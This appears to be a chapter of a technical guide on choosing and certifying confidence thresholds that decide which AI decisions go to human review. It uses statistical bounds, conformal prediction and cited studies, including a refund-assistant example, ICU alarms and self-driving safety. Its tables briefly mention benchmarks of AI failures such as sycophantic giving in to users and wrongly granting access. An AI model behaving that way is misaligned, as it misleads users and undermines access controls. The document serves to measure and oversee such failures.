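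The labels helped because Jev had no information about how common each failure was. Across all benchmarks combined, its probabilities were close to the actual frequencies, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.047. The median ECE within a single benchmark was 0.168. The combined figure was lower because probabilities that were too high on some benchmarks offset those that were too low on others. The team tried a standard correction that estimates failure rates from the scores alone. It lowered the median F1 to between 0.57 and 0.69, so the labels contained information that the scores did not.

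Part of the gain comes from using F1 as the measure. Even if the scores were perfectly calibrated, the threshold that gives the highest F1 would be half of that F1, or about 0.42 here, so a threshold of 0.5 would be slightly too high.

The results are also weaker where the labels are better. On the eight benchmarks whose labels the team considered validated, fitting the threshold on ten cases lowered F1 by 0.025. The gain came from benchmarks where a rule or another language model had supplied the labels and the team had not measured how well those labels agreed with people's judgments. Some of the fitted thresholds may simply have adapted to how strict those rules or models were.

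Individual benchmarks show how differently fitting can turn out. The fitted thresholds in this table come from cross-validation.

| Benchmark | AUROC | F1 at 0.5 | F1 after fitting | F1 if everything is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor Trust (wrongly granting access) | 0.953 | 0.095 | 0.928 | 0.627 |
| SycophancyEval (giving in to the user's view) | 0.540 | 0.640 | 0.901 | 0.901 |
| ConfAIde (privacy violations) | 0.917 | 0.706 | 0.550 | 0.310 |

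On Tensor Trust, Jev ranked the cases very well but rarely gave a probability above 0.5, so lowering the threshold solved nearly all of the problem. The other two results show the limits of fitting.

### When the ranking is poor

On SycophancyEval, F1 also rose a lot, but only to the level that Jev would reach by flagging every case. If a share *p* of cases are failures, flagging all of them misses nothing and gives

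$$F_1=\frac{2p}{2p+(1-p)}=\frac{2p}{1+p}$$

Here 82% of the cases counted as failures, so the result is 0.901. Jev's ranking was barely better than guessing, and the fitted threshold could not improve on the simplest possible rule. (Guo and colleagues also found that the labels recorded wrong answers, whether or not the model had given in to the user.) An organisation should therefore compare any fitted threshold with reviewing everything and reviewing nothing.

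A larger sample doesn't solve this problem. Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, trained 45 image classifiers to recognise glaucoma, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. Each classifier learned from one of three public collections and then labelled photographs from the other two. The classifiers' average AUC was 0.913 on new photographs from their own collections and 0.702 on the others, so both the ranking and the threshold worked less well on the other collections.

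The team took a random 10% of each new collection, or 48 to 70 photographs, fitted a threshold on them and tested it on the other 90%. It repeated this with 200 random samples. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of diseased and healthy eyes that the classifier classified correctly.

| Share of new photographs used for fitting | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (old threshold) | 0.616 |
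| 5% | 0.634 |
| 10% | 0.639 |
| 20% | 0.644 |
| 30% | 0.645 |

More labels made little difference because there was little left to gain. If the scores of diseased and healthy eyes follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.702 limits balanced accuracy to about

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(0.702)}{\sqrt{2}}\right)\approx 0.65$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The fitted thresholds were already near that limit. On a fourth collection, where the classifiers ranked no better than chance, fitting left balanced accuracy at about 0.50.

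Fitting the threshold mostly reduced false alarms at the expense of missing more disease. With 10% of the photographs, the classifiers cleared 67% of healthy eyes instead of 51%, but caught 61% of diseased eyes instead of 73%. The fitting rule gave the two errors equal weight. A clinic that worries more about missed disease might prefer the old threshold, or fit a new one that gives missed disease more weight.

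Some of the old thresholds were also arbitrary. Most classifiers trained on one of the collections separated its validation photographs perfectly, so many thresholds tied for best. Across all 45 classifiers, the chosen values ranged from 0.08 to 0.95. So a threshold can fail in a new setting partly because many other values would have worked equally well on the original data.

### Luck in the sample

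On the privacy benchmark in the first table, fitting a new threshold lowered F1 from 0.706 to 0.550, even though Jev ranked the cases well and 0.5 was already a reasonable threshold. Only 18 of the 98 cases were failures, so each half had about nine. When the existing threshold is close to the best one, a new estimate from a few cases can improve results only slightly and can easily make them worse.

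The refund assistant would have this problem more severely because it is wrong on only 8% of requests. A random sample of ten contains no errors 43% of the time:

$$0.92^{10}\approx 0.43$$

If a small labelled sample contains no failures, every threshold looks perfect, and fitting one would result in no review at all. Ten labels worked for Jev partly because failures were common on most of the benchmarks, so a sample of ten usually included both successes and failures.

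Cif, Souei and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of cases can matter in *Foundation-model-based multi-label phenotyping of combined hyperkinetic movement disorders*. Their system uses videos of patients to identify which of eight kinds of involuntary movement they have. To adapt it to a group of 12 children, doctors chose five whose results would set the final decision rule, and the team tested the rule on the other seven. For each kind of movement, the team had to choose a threshold and a way of combining scores from different parts of the video, so five children determined 16 settings. The team limited the range of thresholds to avoid rules that reported a movement in everyone or in no one.

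The team measured the overlap between the system's list of movements and the doctors' list, where 1 is perfect. The overlap was 0.61 for a general rule with no local fitting and 0.63 after fitting on the five children the doctors chose. The team then tried fitting on each of the 792 possible groups of five children. The median overlap was 0.56, and the middle 90% of results ranged from 0.43 to 0.69. Fitting on a typical group may therefore have been no better than using the general rule, although the comparison is inexact because each group leaves a different seven children for the test. This also means that the range reflects luck in which children were used for the test as well as for the fitting.

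Fitting on five chosen patients appeared to work much better in a second group of 20 adults, raising the overlap from 0.49 to 0.81. But 2,000 random groups of five gave a median of 0.64, with 0.81 at the very top of their results. Shuffling the true labels among the patients gave a median of 0.66. Nearly all the adults had the same two kinds of movement, so a rule could score well without telling one patient from another.

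The doctors had chosen their patients before seeing any results, looking for clear labels, good videos and at least one example of each movement. These criteria were sensible, but Cif and colleagues found that neither coverage of the movements nor agreement among the doctors reliably predicted a good outcome. An organisation that fits a threshold on one small sample sees only one result, so it can't tell whether it happened to pick a good sample.

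A strict error tolerance makes small samples even less reliable. Cao and colleagues also refitted their threshold on 25, 50 or 100 documents from the new collection, again aiming for an error rate of at most 5%. The table shows the error rate on the remaining documents, averaged over three random samples.

| New collection | Old threshold | 25 documents | 50 documents | 100 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
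| Chemicals and diseases | 0% | 14% | 17% | 14% |
| Diseases | 2% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Genes | 23% | 17% | 45% | 46% |
| Proteins, DNA, RNA and cells | 11% | 13% | 13% | 10% |

None of the refitted thresholds met the 5% tolerance on average. The two highest figures are probably exaggerated, because the reported averages and spreads fit a case where one of the three samples produced a threshold that nothing passed, which the calculation counted as 100% error. The other two samples would then have error rates of about 17% to 18%, still far above the tolerance.

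Refitting was still useful on the disease collection. With 25 documents, it raised the share of correct names above the threshold from 10% to 68%, with an error rate of 8%. That result might satisfy an organisation that tolerates 10% errors, but one with a 5% limit would have put into use a threshold that it wrongly believed met the limit.

### Choosing and judging on the same cases

These misses are partly to be expected when the same cases are used both to choose a threshold and to estimate its error rate. The threshold that looks best on a sample is often one that happened to avoid errors there. Its apparent error rate is then too low, even if the labels are correct and the sample is random.

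Suppose the retailer tries five thresholds, and all of them have a true selective error rate of 10%. It tests each on a separate random sample of 20 requests above that threshold and keeps the one with the fewest errors. Each threshold makes two errors on average, but the chance that at least one of the five makes none is

$$1-\left(1-0.9^{20}\right)^5\approx 48\%$$

The threshold with the lowest observed error rate shows 3% on average, but only because the retailer picked the luckiest result. All the thresholds are equally good, so the next 20 requests will again contain two errors on average, or 10%.

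In practice, an organisation usually tests all its thresholds on the same cases. This makes the bias smaller, because most of the requests above 0.90 are also above 0.95, so the results rise and fall together. The bias still grows with the number of thresholds and shrinks with the number of cases. The retailer's original 1.7% has only a slight bias, because the retailer chose from just a few thresholds and had checked 600 requests above the one it chose.

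Guo and colleagues measured a similar effect when they chose among 15 to 40 ways of questioning Jev and combining its answers. They picked the best method on one half of a benchmark, then compared its score on the other half with the best score any method achieved there. Reporting that best score would have overstated F1 by a median of 0.039, and by 0.176 in the worst case. For AUROC, the overstatement reached about 0.13 on two benchmarks with fewer than 50 cases, but the median was only 0.008 on benchmarks with at least 150 cases and enough of both outcomes.

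The remedy is to test the threshold on cases that weren't used to choose it. Researchers can do this because they have many more labels than they use for fitting. A retailer with ten checked requests could fit on five and test on five, but it would have a worse threshold and almost no evidence of how well it works.

Among the new shop's ten requests, those above the 0.86 threshold are all correct only because the retailer set the threshold just above the highest-scoring error. If staff check eight more requests above 0.86, the chance of finding no errors is 85% with a true error rate of 2%, and still 43% with a rate of 10%. The threshold may be good, but the retailer needs to check many more cases to show that.

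## How many checked cases are needed to vouch for a threshold

Eight error-free checks were far too few for the retailer to vouch for the new shop's threshold. It needs enough checks to make an error rate above its tolerance implausible. That number depends mostly on the tolerance, but also rises with each error staff find and each extra threshold the retailer considers.

### When staff find no errors

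If the true selective error rate is *r* and the cases are independent, the chance that *n* checked cases above the threshold contain no errors is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The retailer wants this chance to be small, at most *δ*, whenever the true rate is at or above its tolerance *α*:

$$(1-\alpha)^n\le\delta\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

With *δ* at 5% and a tolerance of 2%, the formula gives 148.3, so staff need to check 149 requests. If they find no errors, the retailer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 2%. Here, 95% confidence means that an assistant with an error rate of 2% or more would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It is unrelated to the assistant's own confidence score.

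| Tolerance | Error-free cases needed above the threshold | Checked cases in all, at 40% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | about 150 |
| 2% | 149 | about 370 |
| 1% | 299 | about 750 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 7,500 |

Halving the tolerance roughly doubles the number of cases, so this kind of checking soon becomes impractical for very rare harms. The last column is larger because only cases above the threshold count. At a threshold of 0.95, the assistant handles 40% of requests alone, and checking the other 60% of a random sample doesn't help measure its error rate on the requests it handles. If the retailer has already chosen a threshold, staff can skip those checks by sampling only the requests above it.

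The same formula applies to factory inspection. Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, tested systems that score how abnormal a product looks in an image. Deng used 150 images of defect-free products to set an alarm threshold, aiming for at least 95% confidence that no more than 10% of such products would set off an alarm. At 95% confidence, the lowest limit that 150 images can support is 1.98%, and a limit of 1% requires 299 images. Even setting the threshold at the highest of the 150 scores would give only 78% confidence in a 1% limit.

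An assistant can be well within the error tolerance and still fail a test that allows no errors. If its true error rate is 1%, half of a 2% tolerance, staff will find no errors in 149 requests only 22% of the time. The retailer therefore needs a test that allows some errors.

### When staff find some errors

The upper confidence bound is the highest error rate still compatible with the checked cases. If staff find *k* errors in *n* cases, the exact version, called the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the rate *U* at which *k* or fewer errors would occur with probability *δ*:

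$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}U^i(1-U)^{n-i}=\delta$$

With no errors, this reduces to the earlier formula. The table applies it to the 1,000 checked refund requests. The last column is for a retailer that tests all three thresholds and picks one.

| Threshold | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound, one threshold | Upper bound, three candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 4 of 400 | 1.0% | 2.3% | 2.7% |
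| 0.90 | 10 of 600 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| 0.80 | 26 of 800 | 3.25% | 4.5% | 4.9% |

Neither 0.95 nor 0.90 passes at a tolerance of 2%, although both observed rates are below it. If those rates held in a larger sample, the retailer would need about 600 cases above 0.95, or 1,500 checked requests in all. For 0.90 it would need about 4,900 cases above the threshold, or more than 8,000 in all, because the observed rate of 1.7% is so close to 2%. Staff would need more than two weeks of traffic just to find that many requests.

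If the retailer had set its tolerance at 3% instead, the 1,000 requests would be enough for both thresholds, because the upper bounds are 2.3% and 2.8%. The examples below use that tolerance. But each bound is valid only if the retailer picked the threshold before seeing the labels.

### Testing several thresholds

A retailer that tries several thresholds on the same cases has several chances to accept a bad one by luck. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, deal with this by treating each candidate threshold as a separate hypothesis test. The retailer lists its candidates before looking at any labels. For each one, it assumes that the true error rate exceeds the tolerance and calculates how likely staff would be to find as few errors as they did. It accepts the threshold only if that probability is very low.

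The simplest version divides the allowed risk equally among the candidates, which statisticians call a Bonferroni correction. With three candidates, each test has to meet a level of 1.67% instead of 5%. The method then guarantees that

$$\Pr(\text{every accepted threshold has an error rate of at most }\alpha)\ge 1-\delta$$

where the probability covers all the samples that staff might have drawn. The retailer can use any accepted threshold, and would normally use the lowest. Here only 0.95 passes, because the upper bound for 0.90 rises to 3.2%. Staff must therefore review 300 requests a day instead of 200.

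The retailer could have avoided dividing the risk by testing the thresholds in a fixed order, each at the full 5%, and stopping at the first failure. Starting from the strictest, 0.95 passes with a bound of 2.3%, 0.90 passes with 2.8%, and 0.80 fails with 4.5%, so the retailer can use 0.90. This works because the procedure can accept a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the order passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The retailer must choose the order in advance, and it can't switch to this method after the divided-risk method has rejected 0.90.

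A fixed order can also fail for lack of data. Suppose the retailer had put a threshold of 0.99 first, and only 50 checked requests scored that high. Even with no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be 5.8%, so the test would stop before reaching 0.95.

If a few candidate thresholds are enough, dividing the risk among them adds fewer checked cases than one might expect. At a tolerance of 2%, a single candidate needs 149 error-free cases. With three candidates, each needs 203. With 59, each needs 351, and with 885, each needs 485. The same checked case can count towards several thresholds.

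Choosing among methods or sample sizes uses up the allowed risk, just as choosing among thresholds does. *ShiftGuard* (2026), which tests ways of deciding when to trust an image classifier, divides its 5% allowed risk among every combination of method, threshold and sample size, with samples of 250, 500 and 1,000 images. A retailer that checks its results at several points also gives its assistant several chances to pass. For example, at a tolerance of 2%, a plan fixed in advance could accept no errors in 149 cases, or up to one error in 236. If staff start with 149 cases and extend to 236 only after finding exactly one error, an assistant with a true error rate of 2% passes 7.5% of the time, not 5%.

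*Symmetry-Aware Likelihood-Orbit Aggregation for Selective Left-Right Claim Verification* (2026) tries many thresholds using ordinary Clopper–Pearson bounds without the correction, so it claims no guarantee and relies on separate test data instead. A retailer can combine the two approaches by choosing a threshold on one sample and testing only that threshold on a new sample at the full 5%.

When no threshold passes, *ShiftGuard* returns "not certified" and leaves the error rate undefined, whereas the left–right study records it as zero. The retailer should follow *ShiftGuard*, since a system that handled no cases alone has not shown that it makes no errors.

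### Certifying a model's stated confidence

Shen used Clopper–Pearson bounds and a divided risk to certify thresholds on small language models' stated confidence. Each model answered 200 calibration questions (the checked cases used to set a threshold) for each of two tasks, and every distinct confidence value was a candidate threshold. Only three combinations of model and task passed at a tolerance of 20%, and the table shows all three.

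| Model and task | Share of test questions handled alone | Error rate on those |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, school science | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, school science | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, common misconceptions | 43.6% | 14.2% |

All three stayed well within 20% on the test questions. At a tolerance of 10%, the method certified no threshold, largely because of the sample size. Even if all 200 questions scored above a single threshold, that threshold would fail with more than 12 errors, or 6%. Dividing the risk among 20 candidate thresholds, roughly the average number of confidence values, lowers the limit to 8 errors, or 4%, so a model that is wrong 8% of the time would rarely pass.

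The test can also reject a system that is good enough. Gemma3-12B got only 10.8% of the science test questions wrong with no review, but the test certified no threshold for it at 20%. It may have made unusually many errors on its 200 calibration questions. A rejection means that the evidence is insufficient, and checking more cases may change the result.

### A guarantee that holds on average

Split conformal prediction is another common way to set thresholds, and its guarantee is easy to confuse with the one above. It sorts the scores of *n* checked cases and puts the cutoff at the score ranked

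$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

counting from the lowest. The chance that the next case scores no higher than the cutoff is then at least 1 − *α*.

For example, the retailer might want staff to see at least 90% of the assistant's wrong decisions. Its 1,000 checked requests include 80 errors, so *k* is 73, and it sets the threshold just above the score of the 73rd error. If errors are independent and no scores tie, the next error has a 73 in 81 (90.1%) chance of going to staff.

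That 90.1% is an average over all the samples the retailer might have drawn. A particular sample may give a worse threshold, and the retailer can't tell whether its own does. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (Noonan, 2026) explains that the share of cases below the cutoff varies between samples according to a Beta distribution, here Beta(73, 8). About 45% of samples would give a threshold that sends fewer than 90% of errors to staff. *Learn then Test* would keep that to at most 5% of samples.

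Deng set an inspection threshold from 150 calibration scores, with a 10% limit on false alarms. Split conformal prediction would put the threshold at the 136th score, and about 54% of calibration samples would then give a threshold that met the limit. Deng used the 142nd score, which raises that share to 97%. On one set of products, average false-alarm rates were between 4.8% and 6.8%. On another, one of six runs reached 12.3%, which can happen even with a valid guarantee because about 3% of calibration samples would still give a threshold that exceeds the limit.

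The two guarantees may also cover different quantities. In the refund example, split conformal prediction controls the share of errors that staff see, while the tolerance caps the share of unreviewed decisions that are wrong. An organisation should check that a method controls the quantity it cares about before comparing sample sizes.

### The cost of many candidates: alarms in intensive care

*Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (Syed and Yasaei, 2026) tests in detail the downside of considering extra candidate thresholds. It used 5,037 hospital alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that can be life-threatening. Experts had judged 71% of the alarms false. The system keeps an alarm, silences it or leaves it for review, and the team wanted 95% confidence that at most 5% of silenced alarms were genuine.

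Each of the 885 candidate rules combined one of 59 thresholds on the probability that an alarm was genuine with one of 15 thresholds on a second score, meant to measure signal reliability. The team ran the whole experiment 15 times with different data splits and random starting points. With about 1,555 calibration alarms, they certified a rule from the full list in 11 of the 15 runs. Using only the 59 probability thresholds, they certified one in 14 runs and silenced 57.3% of false alarms on average, compared with 37.7% for the full list.

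In a stricter version, the team chose a rule on one part of the calibration alarms and tested it on the other part.

| Candidate rules | Runs certified, out of 15 | False alarms silenced |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 4.9% |
| 8 | 6 | 16.9% |
| 30 | 7 | 21.4% |
| 59 | 6 | 19.9% |
| 885 | 1 | 3.9% |
| List chosen separately in each run | 8 | 28.7% |

A list of three probably contained no good rule in most runs, while the list of 885 made each test too strict. For the last row, the team used the first part of the calibration alarms to choose the list and kept the rest for an independent test. This raised certified runs from 1 to 8, but most of the improvement came from dropping the signal-reliability score, since the best fixed list already certified 7.

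Syed and Yasaei call this finding exploratory because they devised the rule for choosing a list after seeing how badly the 885 candidates did. The 15 runs also reuse the same alarms. The results are good evidence that a long list can be harmful, but they don't show what length is best for other systems.

The team also compared the correction with simpler methods, using the 59 probability thresholds and all the calibration alarms. With a 5% tolerance, choosing a threshold by its observed error rate silenced 82.8% of false alarms but exceeded the tolerance on new alarms in 10 of 15 runs. Ordinary Clopper–Pearson bounds certified a threshold in 14 runs, 3 of which exceeded the tolerance. The corrected method, which divides the risk, also certified a threshold in 14 runs. None of them exceeded the tolerance, but the method silenced only 57.3% of false alarms.

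With split conformal prediction, the error rate among silenced alarms stayed within a 5% tolerance in all 15 runs, and the system silenced 68.3% of false alarms. At a 2% tolerance, the error rate stayed within the limit in only 8 of 15 runs, because the method controlled how many genuine alarms the system silenced rather than the error rate among silenced alarms.

A fixed testing order would not have worked well here. In 15 of 18 runs, including three on the benchmark's published split, the lowest probability threshold silenced no alarms. A test that started there would have stopped immediately for lack of cases. A shorter list of thresholds that started higher would avoid this problem.

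### When more data will not help

Syed and Yasaei also estimated how many calibration alarms are needed at each tolerance for every run to certify a rule. The table gives their estimates for the main experiment and for the published split, where the system was better at separating genuine from false alarms (AUROC 0.953, compared with 0.926 in the main experiment).

| Tolerance | Main experiment, 885 candidates | Main experiment, 59 candidates | Published split, 885 candidates | Published split, 59 candidates |
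|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 5% | 4,000 | 2,000 | 800 | 500 |
| 2% | over 8,000 | over 8,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| 1% | over 8,000 | never | over 8,000 | over 8,000 |

"Never" means that even in the smallest group large enough to test, more than 1% of silenced alarms were genuine, so further labels would only confirm that the system exceeded the tolerance. The other figures are projections that assume future alarms will have the same pattern of scores, so they are useful for planning but don't guarantee success.

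*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives a simple calculation that an organisation can do before labelling more cases. If a system is wrong on a share *μ* of all cases and the tolerance *α* is lower, the share of cases that need review is at least

$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

This minimum assumes perfect ranking, so that every reviewed case is one the model got wrong. For a model that is wrong 24% of the time when it marks names in text, a 10% tolerance requires review of at least 15.6% of cases, however many labels the organisation has. The refund assistant is wrong 8% of the time, so a 3% tolerance requires review of at least 5.2%. A retailer whose staff could review only 3% of requests would need a better assistant or a higher tolerance.

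### Counting events as well as cases

A system can have a low error rate on the cases it handles alone and still miss many events. Across the 15 runs with the full list of 885 candidates, the alarm system silenced 105 of 4,323 genuine alarms (2.4%) at a tolerance of 5%. At a tolerance of 10%, it silenced 690 (16%). Those 690 made up 6.8% of all the alarms it silenced, so the selective error rate was within the 10% tolerance.

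An organisation needs enough checked events to limit the share that its system misses, and even a large sample may contain few events. In *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 123 lung cancer patients, 28 of whom died within two years. A model estimated each patient's risk of death, and a conformal rule released low-risk patients without review. The team repeatedly split the patients at random into 31 for adjusting the model's estimates, 31 for calibrating the rule and 61 for testing it.

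One version of the rule set a separate threshold from the patients who had died, so that it would miss at most 10% of deaths on average. The conformal formula then needs

$$n\ge\frac{1}{\alpha}-1=9$$

deaths in the calibration sample, because with eight or fewer the required rank *k* is higher than *n*. The 31 calibration patients included about 7.1 deaths on average. When there were too few, the rule had no usable threshold and sent every patient to review.

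The alternative was to set a single threshold from all the calibration patients. Most of them had survived, so the threshold mainly reflected the survivors.

| Source of the threshold | Patients reviewed | Share of patients who died whom the rule released |
|---|---|---|
| All patients together | 42.5% | 39.0% |
| Patients who died and patients who survived, separately | 95.6% | 1.7% |

The single threshold released 39% of the patients who died, even though the rule's prediction included the true outcome for 91% of patients, above its 90% target. The separate thresholds were much safer, mainly because they sent nearly everyone to review.

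Li and colleagues calculated that 55 calibration patients would give about a 90% chance of at least nine deaths. The rule would still not have been very useful, since it sent about 85% of patients to review even with 61 calibration patients. Nine deaths are also enough only for a guarantee that holds on average. For 95% confidence that the rule misses at most 10% of deaths, the error-free formula requires 29 deaths, one more than occurred in the whole group of 123 patients.

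The retailer faces the same problem if it wants staff to see 90% of wrong refusals. If half of the assistant's errors are wrong refusals, they make up 4% of requests. The retailer would then need to check about 225 requests to find nine wrong refusals, and about 725 to find 29.

### Cases that depend on one another

The calculations so far assume that each checked case provides independent evidence, but related requests provide less. In the extreme case, *m* identical requests from each of *b* customers provide only about as much evidence as *b* independent requests, as *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) shows for conformal thresholds.

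For less extreme cases, Noonan derives an effective sample size for thresholds, using a formula that statisticians have long applied to surveys:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here *m* is the number of cases in each group, and *ρ* is the correlation between two cases in the same group. For Noonan's thresholds, *ρ* measures whether two scores tend to fall on the same side of the threshold. For an error rate, it measures whether two decisions tend to be right or wrong together.

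Suppose the 400 checked requests above 0.95 came from 80 customers with five requests each, and *ρ* is 0.25. The denominator is 2, so the 400 requests count as about 200 independent ones. With the same 1% observed error rate, the upper confidence bound rises from 2.3% to about 3.1%, and the threshold no longer meets a 3% tolerance. The 3.1% figure is approximate because the Clopper–Pearson bound is exact only for independent cases.

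Large groups matter more than the average group size suggests. If 350 of the 400 requests are unrelated and the other 50 concern one faulty product, the average group contains only 1.1 requests. The formula for unequal groups replaces *m* with the sum of the squared group sizes divided by the total number of cases. Here that is 7.1. With a *ρ* of 0.25, the sample gives about as much information as 158 independent requests.

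The effective sample size also depends on the threshold. In a collection of documents that Noonan tested, 1,000 rows gave as much information as about 217 independent rows for estimating the median score, but 621 for estimating the score that only 5% exceed. An organisation therefore can't use one effective sample size for every purpose.

Other studies have checked for dependence by changing which cases they count. *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (2026), which tests whether photographs meet the standard for identity documents, used many images of the same people. Its method aimed to withhold clearance from at least 90% of photographs that broke the rules. With at most three calibration images per person, it did so for 92%. When the team resampled whole people from the full calibration set, the average was 89%, with most results between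 86% and 91%. Dependence seems to have made little difference there, although neither check provides a formal guarantee.

Syed and Yasaei's 5,037 alarms came from only 2,260 recordings. Resampling whole recordings didn't change which rules passed, but this kind of check fails when a sample contains no errors, because every resample will also have an error rate of zero, however few recordings there are.

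If images from the same production batch are related, Deng recommends treating the batch, not each image, as the unit. The retailer could likewise check only one request per customer. It would then need to give more weight to customers who make many requests, or the sample would underrepresent them.

### A guarantee for each group

A guarantee for all requests together doesn't cover each kind of request separately, even when the cases are independent. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) points out that a rule can stay within its tolerance for the majority while exceeding it for a minority. Syed and Yasaei found this in alarms without a usable pulse signal, which made up 6% of all alarms. At a tolerance of 5%, 7.5% of the silenced alarms in this group were genuine, compared with 2.9% when all signals were present.

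If 12 of the roughly 20 Spanish requests in the retailer's sample score above 0.90 and the assistant gets all 12 right, the upper confidence bound on its error rate above that threshold is still 22%. To vouch for a 3% tolerance, staff would need 99 error-free Spanish requests above the threshold. That means checking about 165 Spanish requests in all, which takes more than two weeks at 10 a day.

*Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (2026) describes a less demanding method, which sets a separate threshold from each group's own cases. Its guarantee holds on average over samples, and applies to quantities that can only fall as the threshold rises. The selective error rate may not do this, but the share of all requests that are both unreviewed and wrong does. If *q* is that share among a group's *n* checked requests, the method chooses the lowest threshold at which

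$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,q+\frac{1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

The second term makes small groups harder to certify. At a tolerance of 3%, even a group with no errors needs at least 33 checked requests before any of its requests can skip review. A group with no checked requests gets the strictest setting.

Separate thresholds can also reduce the amount of review. *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (2026) examines systems that read several fields from a document, including the case where the confidence score can't separate right from wrong answers within a field. In that case, with enough data, every answer can skip review in a field whose error rate is below the tolerance, but no threshold can meet the tolerance in a field whose error rate is above it. A single threshold for all fields would send some answers from the reliable fields to review unnecessarily.

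Testing many groups uses up the allowed risk just as testing many thresholds does. If the retailer wants 95% confidence in all five of its languages at once and considers three thresholds for each, it has 15 tests. At a 3% tolerance, each test then needs 188 error-free cases instead of 99. Syed and Yasaei conclude that their small groups of alarms could not support separate certificates, and suggest that a hospital could choose not to silence alarms in those groups. The retailer could similarly send all Spanish requests to staff at first, as with the post-Christmas returns.

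## Failures too rare to appear in the first weeks

The retailer can measure the refund assistant's ordinary errors within a few weeks because the assistant makes dozens of them. Other failures are unlikely to occur even once in that time, but are so serious that one a year would be too many. Suppose the assistant also replies to each customer, and the retailer most fears a reply that contains another customer's address and order history. Software scans all 7,000 replies from the first two weeks and finds no such leak.

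An assistant that sends 7,000 replies every two weeks and leaks data once in 50,000 replies has an 87% chance of getting through its first two weeks without a leak, but would then leak data three or four times a year. By the formula for error-free samples, 7,000 replies without a leak rule out only rates above about one in 2,300 at 95% confidence, which still allows up to 78 leaks a year.

Koopman and Wagner (2020) point out in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* that individually rare situations can also be common in total. If there are 200 kinds of unusual request and each arrives once in 100,000 requests, about 186 of them will not have appeared in the first 7,000. Together, those 186 kinds will arrive about once every 540 requests, or nearly once a day. Most will be harmless, but the first weeks provide no evidence about which are harmful.

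### The road-safety calculation

Developers of self-driving cars face the same problem on a larger scale. In 2013, about 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in the US. The research institute RAND calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher than that. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance.

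Engineers usually have some reason to trust a vehicle before the road test, such as simulation results or a simple, verified emergency braking system. Bayesian inference combines this earlier belief, called a prior, with the test results. But a complete prior gives a probability to every possible failure rate, and hardly anyone can justify that much detail. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the part of the prior that they can defend. The calculation then uses whichever complete prior consistent with that statement gives the most pessimistic answer.

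Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied this to the RAND example in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. Their assessor states a prior confidence that the vehicle is at least a hundred times safer than the average driver, and wants 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as that driver.

| Prior confidence that the vehicle is a hundred times safer | Fatality-free miles needed |
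|---|---|
| Not used (RAND's calculation) | 275 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 10% | 476 million |

In the second row, the assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 in the vehicle's favour and needs 19 to 1, which is 95%. Under the worst prior, the remaining 10% is the probability that the vehicle is only just more dangerous than the average driver. Such a vehicle would have a 47% chance of driving 69 million miles without a fatality, compared with 99% for one a hundred times safer. A record with no fatalities therefore multiplies the odds by about 2.1, which is just enough to reach 19 to 1.

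Most of the confidence in that row came from the prior, because an inadequate vehicle would pass the road test nearly half the time. The two 95% figures also mean different things. In RAND's calculation, a vehicle worse than the average driver would pass at most 5% of the time, whereas the Bayesian figure is the probability that this vehicle is safe enough, for someone who accepts the prior.

### A limited claim about the next period

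A retailer deciding whether to run its assistant for another month needs to know the chance of a leak in that month, not the leak rate over the assistant's whole life. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes basing decisions on this shorter-term chance. The operator limits the chance of a mishap over a further period and, if that period passes safely, uses the experience to justify a longer or busier one.

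An earlier form of the idea comes from aviation. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, start with the probability *P* that aircraft software has no fault capable of causing a serious failure. If faulty software fails on each flight with probability *q*, the chance of *n* flights without a failure is

$$P+(1-P)(1-q)^n$$

The first term stays the same however many flights there are. A new type of aircraft may make only about 1,000 test flights, whereas the whole fleet may eventually make 100 million or more. Rushby and colleagues therefore suggest requiring only enough confidence to fly a few aircraft for six months. Six safe months would then help justify another six with a larger fleet.

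The calculation relies on a theorem in Strigini and Povyakalo's *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (2013). After *r* cases without a mishap, the chance that the next *m* are also free of mishaps is at least the lowest value, over all possible *q*, of

$$\frac{P+(1-P)(1-q)^{r+m}}{P+(1-P)(1-q)^{r}}$$

The assessor only has to state *P*. The theorem shows that no other belief about how often a faulty system fails could give a lower answer.

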